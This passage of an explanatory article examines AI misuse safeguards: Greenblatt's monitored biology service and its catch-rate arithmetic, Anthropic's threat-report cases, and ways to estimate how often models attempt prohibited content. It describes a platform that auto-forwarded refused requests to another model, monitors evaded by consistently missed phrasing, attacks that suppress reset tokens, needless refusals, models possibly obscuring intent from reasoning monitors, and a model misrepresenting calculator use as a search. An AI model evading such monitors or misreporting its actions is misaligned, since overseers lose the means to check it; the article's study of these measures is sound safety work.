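| Simulated cyberattacks | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
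| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing binding proteins | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

This may be why Fable 5.2 still sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 instead of the newest Opus. A fallback model protects against misuse only if it is clearly weaker in the blocked subject, so the provider has to keep an older model running. Legitimate users whose requests trigger the classifiers then fall further behind everyone else with each release.

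Most of the figures on how well these blocks perform come from Anthropic. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) argued that whether people can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The essay proposed legislation that would cover testing and auditing.

### A separate service for biologists

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a stricter separation in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. The developer would remove biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from the main model's training data. It would then fine-tune a copy on the missing material and sell access to that copy as a separate, more expensive service. Customers would have to prove their identity, for example with a passport. Several different AI monitors would check each exchange, and human specialists would read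 the most suspicious ones. The developer would ban anyone the specialists caught and report them to the FBI.

Greenblatt's main point is that the monitoring can be quite unreliable and still work. Suppose that an attacker needs answers to 100 questions, and that the company catches each dangerous question with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

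This calculation depends heavily on the number of questions. For someone who needs only ten answers, the chance falls to 40%. Greenblatt doubts that so few answers would help much with a biological weapon, but accepts that the disagreement might depend on this.

The formula also assumes that each question carries an independent chance of being caught. If an attacker finds a way of asking that the monitors consistently miss, they can ask a hundred questions with little more risk than asking one. Greenblatt proposes varying the monitors, for instance by showing some only the question and others only the answer, and banning people before they can experiment much.

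Even if the 99.4% figure is right, about one attacker in 200 would get through. Greenblatt would therefore shut the service down or tighten it considerably if more than three FBI investigations were open at once.

Anthropic now does much of what Greenblatt suggested, including vetting, monitoring, bans and reports to the authorities. The main difference is that Greenblatt's public model would have little knowledge of biology, so a jailbreak would get little out of it, whereas someone who defeats Fable's classifiers has access to all of Mythos's knowledge. But Fable can now explain laboratory results to patients and help doctors with clinical work, which a model trained without biology would do badly.

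For cybersecurity, the two approaches are closer. Greenblatt thought that a developer probably could not keep hacking skills out of its main model, and proposed monitoring that model instead. The proposal allows for more failures here, on the grounds that AI mainly makes hacking cheaper. Greenblatt suggested that a developer might keep the damage below $100 million by allowing no more than about 100,000 criminal requests. That limit looks high now that AI agents can carry out much of an attack on their own.

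Anthropic is introducing a system that may also weaken monitoring. Many businesses objected to Anthropic storing their data for 30 days, so the new system keeps it on the customer's own servers. Automated checks still run, but by default the customer does any human review. That is reasonable if the danger is a rogue employee, but much less so if it is the customer as a whole. Greenblatt's scheme, by contrast, relied on the developer's own reviewers.

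OpenAI has taken some similar steps. DW reported in the summer that OpenAI had also been asked to limit a new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Anthropic's November comparison of hacking scores uses a separate OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, instead of the public GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI also distinguishes between general and specialist users.

### What a blocked request reveals about a user

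A block tells the provider something about the person as well as the request, and in principle this could help it find attackers. How much it reveals depends on how often legitimate users trigger the same block. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{attacker} \mid \text{block})}{P(\text{legitimate} \mid \text{block})} = \frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{legitimate})} \times \frac{P(\text{block} \mid \text{attacker})}{P(\text{block} \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

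Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and the classifiers fire in 95% of attackers' sessions and 5% of other people's. A single block multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 19, raising the chance to only about 1 in 530. Three blocks would raise it to 41% if they were independent, but they are not, because people tend to ask about the same subject repeatedly. A virologist might also trigger the classifiers in 95% of sessions, and then no number of blocks would change the odds. A wider safety margin makes a block weaker evidence that someone who works in the subject is an attacker.

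The provider therefore has to look at what users do around a blocked request. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes notable cases the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, including five that concern biology. In one of them, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, researchers wanted help with a grant proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous. Anthropic blocked the request. It later discovered that the researchers were using an outside platform that got round its regional restrictions and automatically sent rejected requests to another company's model.

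The platform is better evidence than the request because it shows that someone had prepared for refusals, but it does not show why. Scientists tired of having ordinary work blocked might also want software that tries another model when one refuses, and people in countries that Anthropic does not serve have to get round its restrictions to use Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases but did not accuse the researchers of intending harm. It argues that sophisticated groups exploit the dual-use nature of biology to maintain "plausible deniability". Some probably do, but biology's dual uses also mean that an innocent researcher can leave the same record as a careful attacker. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that the company did not name the researchers or their institutions, so outsiders cannot investigate the cases.

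The chikungunya case also shows that users whose requests are blocked may still get an answer elsewhere. If the other company's model answered the researchers, they lost nothing because of the block.

In many of the cybersecurity cases, Anthropic stopped the users only after they had done serious damage. It found a Russian espionage group that had used Claude in operations against Ukrainian and European targets and had stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from an authority in North Africa. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. In one campaign, an attacker used a victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks. Such theft is a problem for any vetted-access programme because the provider has checked the customer, not the person using the stolen key.

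### Known cases and the share of misuse prevented

It would be useful to know what fraction of attempted misuse the safeguards stop. If *B* is the number of attempts they stop and *M* the number that succeed, the fraction is

$$\frac{B}{B+M}$$

A threat report can help to count *B*, but it includes only the successes that the company eventually noticed. If Anthropic had stopped five dangerous biology projects, its report could look the same whether it had missed five others, meaning its safeguards prevented half, or 95 others, meaning they prevented 5%. Anthropic also says that it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so they are not a fair sample of what it caught.

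Larger collections of cases have the same limitation. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, 67.3% of which had used AI for work such as writing malware. This figure covers only the accounts that Anthropic caught, and malware may be easier to recognise than other preparations for an attack, in which case the true share would be lower.

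The September report found no misuse of Fable or Mythos except one case of distillation. The safeguards may have worked well, but there are other possible explanations. Fable was available to the public for only about two of the nine months the report covered, and attackers could use older Claude models with weaker blocks or another company's models instead. Some may also have misused Fable without Anthropic noticing.

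To estimate what fraction of misuse attempts it catches, a company needs a set of attempts whose total it already knows, so that it can count the ones it misses. Greenblatt suggested having specialists in biology and AI send about 50 varied dangerous requests through the service to see whether they could finish before the company caught them. The result would apply only to attackers who behave like the testers, but a company could publish it without revealing anything about its customers.

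## Counting refusals to see whether the base model still attempts prohibited content

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so a developer may want to know how much prohibited content the refusals prevent. If the base model would rarely produce such content, a failure of the refusals would do much less damage than if it would produce it whenever someone asked. A developer could log refusals in normal use and treat each one as a sign that the base model would have answered.

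But a count of refusals mixes two quantities: how often users ask for prohibited content, and how often the base model would produce it when they do. Suppose 5% of requests ask for such content and the base model would supply it 45% of the time. It then attempts prohibited content in 0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25% of all answers. The figure would be the same if only 2.25% of requests asked for it and the base model always complied, which would be a much worse model with better-behaved users. ("Attempt" here means that a model begins to write prohibited content. It implies no intention, and the content may be wrong or useless.)

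A model that opens with an apology has written nothing prohibited, so an ordinary refusal is not evidence of an attempt. It shows only that the model treated the request as one to decline. The base model might have declined too, since pretrained models also refuse many harmful requests. A refusal token at the start of an answer has the same limitation. To count attempts, a developer has to examine text that a model has begun to write.

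### Three ways to count attempts

In the first design, the developer leaves the base model unchanged and puts a second, fine-tuned model between it and the user. The second model reads each answer and refuses to pass on prohibited content, so the number of refusals equals the number of attempts by the base model, except where the second model makes mistakes. Safety classifiers that check answers already work much like this. While the main model is writing, the classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the output if its score passes a threshold. In services such as Claude Fable 5, however, the main model is also trained to refuse, so the number of blocked answers reflects only the attempts that this training failed to prevent.

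In the second design, one model does both jobs. The developer trains it to stop partway through a prohibited answer and emit a marker, a special token that the software records and hides from the user. This is cheaper, but the tuned model writes the text before the marker and may begin prohibited answers less often than the base model did.

In the third, the developer runs the base model on the same prompts as the public model and withholds its answers. A human or automated grader then counts how many of those answers contain prohibited content.

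| Design | Model that writes the text | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|
| Second model refuses to pass on the output | Base model | Base model's answers that the second model judges prohibited |
| Tuned model stops and emits a marker | Tuned model | Tuned model's own partial answers that it treats as prohibited |
| Base model runs with its output withheld | Base model | Base model's answers that the grader judges prohibited |

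A marker at the very start of an answer mostly counts harmful requests, while one that appears later is more likely to count attempts to fulfil them. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained models to produce a "red flag" token at any point in a harmful answer, while otherwise changing their behaviour as little as possible. They found that training a model to produce the flag immediately after the prompt forced it to judge the prompt, which also made the flag more likely in refusals. For two of their three models, they therefore trained the flag to appear only after a minimum number of tokens.

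The same answers can also produce different counts, depending on the threshold the operator sets for the detector. Xhonneux and colleagues treated an answer as flagged if the token's probability passed 0.001 in two models and 0.01 in the third, even if the model never produced the token.

### Learning to abandon an unsafe answer

Researchers have built several systems of the second kind, all to make answers safer. The markers in these systems might also measure what the base model attempts, but this is an inference from how the systems work, and no published experiment appears to have tested it directly.

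The best-documented early example is by Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*. They started from the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, because the chat versions had already had a lot of safety training. For each harmful request *x* they had a safe answer *y*<sup>+</sup> and an unsafe one. They cut the unsafe answer off at random points until a safety classifier judged the remaining fragment, *u*, to be unsafe. They then fine-tuned the model to minimise

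$$L = -\log p(\text{reset},\, y^+ \mid x, u) \;-\; \log p(y^+ \mid x)$$

The first term trains the model to write a reset token and then a safe answer after an unsafe fragment. The second is ordinary training on safe answers. The fragment appears only as context, so the loss never trains the model to write it.

This stage had little effect, so the researchers added a second one, using direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers. In some pairs, the better answer started unsafely, reset and continued safely, while the worse one stayed unsafe. In others, the better answer was safe throughout, while the worse one started safely, reset and became unsafe. When the finished model produces a reset token, the software deletes everything before it and shows the user only what follows.

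Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 1,033 harmful prompts. The comparison models trained on the same data without resets.

| Model and training | Unsafe final answers | Answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, comparison model | 10.8% | None |
| Gemma, resets, first stage only | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma, resets, both stages | 6.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama, comparison model | 5.2% | None |
| Llama, resets, first stage only | 4.8% | 0.2% |
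| Llama, resets, both stages | 1.5% | 49.9% |

This worked well as a safety method, and the models lost no measurable helpfulness. But counting resets would have greatly overstated how often Llama attempted unsafe answers. Llama reset in half of its answers, while the comparison model gave unsafe answers to only about one prompt in twenty. When the researchers made the reset token much less likely, unsafe answers from the reset-trained Llama only doubled, from 1.5% to about 3%. If that setting removed nearly all the resets, only about one reset in 33 had been preventing an unsafe answer.

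Many resets came after text that was already safe. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asked for a tutorial on spreading fake news. Llama politely declined, reset, and then declined again at greater length. The training did little to discourage this, because it treated a reset after safe text as worse only when an unsafe answer followed. The researchers mention that they could have added pairs to penalise needless resets, but they did not try it. These false alarms delay users by about a second on harmful prompts, and the models almost never reset on ordinary ones. But a developer cannot measure how often the model attempts prohibited content by counting resets, because the count includes the false alarms.

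Other resets are hard to classify. In another example, Llama wrote "Sure," and then reset. The comparison model began its answer to the same prompt with "Certainly!" and went on to write a violent manifesto, so the reset may well have stopped something similar. But "Sure" alone contains nothing prohibited. Before counting attempts, a developer has to decide how much text qualifies as one, and a model trained to reset as early as possible will leave very little text to judge.

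How often a model writes unsafe answers also depends on how the software picks each token. The results above come from always picking the most probable one. When the researchers made the choice more random, as many services do, the share of unsafe answers from the comparison Llama model rose from 5.2% to 14.4%, so an attempt rate measured under one setting does not apply to a service that uses another.

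### Markers with categories

Sel and colleagues gave their BSAFE method a separate marker for each safety policy, so an operator could make a model stop more readily for one kind of content without affecting the others. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more efficient version, in which the model emits one token for the category of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete, then continues from the last safe point.

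With category labels, a developer could count prohibited chemistry and hate speech separately. The ten categories in the 2026 tests include illicit drugs, public safety and "dangerous content", but none is specific to biological weapons or hacking. A developer concerned with those would have to define its own categories and check how reliably the model marks each one.

After fine-tuning on safe answers with violations inserted, the model practises on answers of its own. Another language model acts as a critic and decides the reward:

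| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without a marker | 1 |
| Writes something unsafe without a marker | −1 |
| Marks a safe passage | −0.5 |
| Marks an unsafe passage and continues well | 1 |
| Marks an unsafe passage but continues badly | −0.2 |

These rewards affect how often markers appear. Suppose a passage is unsafe with probability *p*, and the model always continues well after marking an unsafe passage. Marking the passage earns *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, and leaving it unmarked earns (1 − *p*) − *p*. Marking is better when *p* is above about 43%. If the developer raised the penalty for a needless marker from 0.5 to 2, the threshold would rise to 60%. The model would then mark fewer borderline passages, even if it wrote just as many.

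One experiment in the paper comes close to testing whether the model still attempts unsafe answers that the markers then stop. On a set of harmful queries, the finished model gave unsafe answers 1% of the time. When the researchers prevented it from producing any markers, this rose to 18%, so the model was still beginning many unsafe answers and the markers were removing nearly all of them. When the researchers prevented markers only in the middle of answers, the rate was 7%, so a detector that checked only the opening would have missed a good share of the unsafe answers.

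However, an instruction-tuned model without this training gave unsafe answers 24% of the time, not 18%. The training had apparently reduced the tendency by a quarter as well as teaching the model to correct itself. Even a perfect count of the finished model's attempts would therefore have understated how often the original model made them. The rewards encourage the model to make fewer attempts, because answering safely from the start avoids the risk that a correction will fail.

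### Recovery from unsafe reasoning

A reasoning model can begin attempting prohibited content in its reasoning, before it starts its answer. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an outside guard model to label each token of a model's reasoning as safe or unsafe, instead of training the model to emit a marker. They saved the reasoning up to the first unsafe point, had the model continue from there, and rewarded it if the final answer was safe. They argue that a model should practise on its own mistakes, because unsafe passages from other sources differ from the ones it produces. For the same reason, a developer that tests a marker on inserted passages may overestimate how often it catches unsafe passages the model writes itself.

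The training greatly increased the paper's "recovery rate", the share of cases with unsafe reasoning in which the final answer was still safe. This rate is a useful measure of safety, but it doesn't measure how often attempts occur. It is 90% for a model whose reasoning turns unsafe in 10 of 1,000 cases and recovers in 9, and also for a model whose reasoning turns unsafe in 500 of 1,000 cases and recovers in 450.

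### From the marker rate to the attempt rate

If a developer knows how often a detector errs, it can correct the count. Let *a* be the share of answers in which an attempt occurs, *d* the chance of a marker when there is an attempt, and *f* the chance of a marker when there is none. The overall marker rate *r* is then

$$r = ad + (1-a)f$$

Solving for *a* gives

$$a = \frac{r-f}{d-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers. The formula works only if *d* is greater than *f*, meaning that markers are more common when there is an attempt than when there isn't.

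Suppose that markers appear in 3% of answers, that the model marks 90% of attempts, and that it wrongly marks 1% of other answers. The estimated attempt rate is

$$a = \frac{0.03-0.01}{0.90-0.01} \approx 2.25\%$$

Now suppose an update makes the model worse at recognising prohibited text, so that *d* falls to 45%, and the model attempts as much as before. The marker rate becomes

$$r = 0.0225 \times 0.45 + 0.9775 \times 0.01 \approx 2\%$$

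The developer sees markers fall by a third. If it still assumes that *d* is 90%, it will calculate an attempt rate of about 1.1% and conclude that the update halved the number of attempts. In fact, the model now finishes 55% of attempts without a marker, up from 10%.

Mistakes about *f* matter even more when attempts are rare. In the same example, if the true false-alarm rate is 2% instead of 1%, the attempt rate is only 1.1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same pattern in content moderation, where false alarms dominate the error for rare violations. A developer needs many labelled answers to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% precisely. With 1,000 answers known to contain no attempt, the margin of error on *f* is about 0.6 percentage points, so the attempt rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 2.9%.

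If *r* is below *f*, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. This is reasonable arithmetic, but a developer should not report a zero as proof that the model has stopped attempting prohibited content. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a quality check on AI agents that caught about a fifth of the kinds of fault present and reported none in one batch. No correction can recover the true rate from a count of zero, and a near-zero count from a weak detector is almost no evidence either way.

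### Real error rates

Real detectors can fall far short of the 90% and 1% in the example. *Self-ReSET* tested its guard model on 2,935 fragments of reasoning from prompts designed to defeat safeguards, using GPT-4o to label which fragments were unsafe. The guard raised 104 false alarms and missed 904 unsafe fragments, and 94.2% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it caught about 65% of unsafe fragments (*d*) and wrongly flagged about 30% of safe ones (*f*).

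The 94.2% figure was so high only because nearly nine in ten of the fragments were unsafe. If the guard had the same error rates in a service where 2.25% of answers contained an attempt, it would flag about 31% of answers, and only about one flag in 21 would be right. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary requests is probably far lower. The correction would also be fragile because *d* and *f* are only 35 points apart, so a one-point error in the measured marker rate would shift the estimate by nearly three points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability when the gap is small.

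The share of fragments flagged also depends on the guard's settings. The guard flagged a fragment when two consecutive tokens looked unsafe. Requiring five would have lowered the share from 61% to 57% on the same text.

*d* and *f* also vary with the request. Suppose that the Llama model with resets attempted unsafe answers as often as the comparison model completed them, 5.2% of the time, and reset at every attempt. Its overall reset rate was 49.9%, so it would also have had to reset in about 47% of its other answers to harmful prompts. On ordinary prompts, the false-alarm rate was close to zero. A developer that measured *f* on ordinary conversations and applied it to harmful requests would therefore have estimated the attempt rate at about 50%, roughly ten times the assumed 5.2%.

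The detection rate varied just as much when Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested their models against several attacks. Under one attack, Gemma gave unsafe final answers 60% of the time but reset only 23.5% of the time, so it cannot have marked more than about 39% of its attempts. Under another, it reset in 92.7% of its answers. The researchers also designed an attack to prevent resets. Compared with a standard attack, it cut Llama's resets from 69% to 36.5% while unsafe answers rose from 16.5% to 21%, so anyone counting only resets would have thought the model was becoming safer.

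Using an outside monitor instead of a marker does not avoid false alarms. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) found in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that some monitors flag refusals as suspicious. This is a particular problem for the first design, because if the second model mistakes the base model's refusals for prohibited content, the count will include cases in which the base model did not attempt any.

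### How training distorts the count

Refusal training can change the tendency that a developer wants to measure, as the drop from 24% to 18% suggests. One way to avoid this is to leave the original model's weights unchanged and intervene only when needed. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that handle images and text. Before each token, a small recogniser reads the frozen model's internal state and estimates whether the answer is about to become unsafe. If so, extra weights switch on at the following token and steer the answer back to safety. They switch off once the risk has passed.

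The frozen model writes every word until the recogniser first fires, so the share of answers in which the recogniser fires at least once is a cleaner measure of that model's attempts. Later firings in the same answer are less informative because the extra weights have by then written some of the text. The recogniser should also not fire when the frozen model refuses by itself. But the models that Ma and colleagues froze had already been through safety training, so the recogniser would count the attempts that this training had failed to prevent. A developer who wanted to measure a model from before its refusal training would have to freeze that earlier version.

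The recogniser still makes mistakes, some of which come from how it was trained. The researchers had to mark exactly where each example was about to become unsafe, and they acknowledge that there is often no single such point. Marking it too early leads to needless interventions, and marking it too late lets unsafe text through. Moving the point would therefore change the count even if the frozen model stayed the same.

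Training the model to lower the count would distort it most seriously. The marker rate would fall whether the model attempted less prohibited content or marked fewer of its attempts. An outside critic that penalizes unmarked violations helps, but only with violations the critic detects. If the critic tends to miss a particular kind of prohibited text, training may shift the model's attempts toward that kind. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) raises the related concern that measurements that rely on reading a model's reasoning would fail if future models learned to obscure their intent.

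A developer can reduce the danger by not using the same tool for training and measurement. *Self-ReSET* used one family of guard models for training and different models to judge the results. A developer could also remeasure *d* and *f* after every round of training, using answers that people have labelled, before drawing conclusions from a change in the marker rate.

### Running another model on the same prompts

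The third design avoids most of these problems because the base model receives no information about the count. OpenAI has built a similar system to predict how its new models will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the deployed model's reply, and had a new model write a replacement that users never saw. Another model graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including prohibited content and deceiving the user about tools. The new model was a safety-trained release candidate, so the results do not measure a base model's attempts, but a developer could run the same procedure on a base model.

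OpenAI's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error. To measure error from the test setup, they had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own period of use and compared the results with what it had actually done. To measure the effect of changes in what users asked, they compared those same results with its answers to prompts from the time of GPT-5.2. The test setup caused most of the largest errors. Without the error it introduced, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

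A 2.5-fold error is still large enough to hide most changes in an attempt rate. But if the base model and the public model answer the same prompts, a difference between them cannot be due to a change in what people ask. This is the most direct way to separate the two questions that a refusal count combines. A fixed set of prompts would also let a developer compare successive models.

Real conversations are a biased sample because the public model's replies affect what users write next. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the request three times, adding three prompts they would not have written if the base model had answered the first. Using only the first prohibited request in each conversation would reduce this bias. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to learn from their data, and left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations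 with attached files. People planning serious misuse may be more likely than others to opt out.

An agent can send an email or delete a file before anyone reads its output, so withholding the output is not enough. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code repository and a record of earlier responses. An automated judge could then hardly tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

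Rare requests are harder to measure. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and requests for serious help with a biological weapon may well be rarer than that. If a model fails in one conversation in ten million, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. For such requests, a developer has to write the prompts itself, as SecureBio and OpenAI do in their tests. It can then measure how often the base model would comply with those prompts, but not how often people send them.
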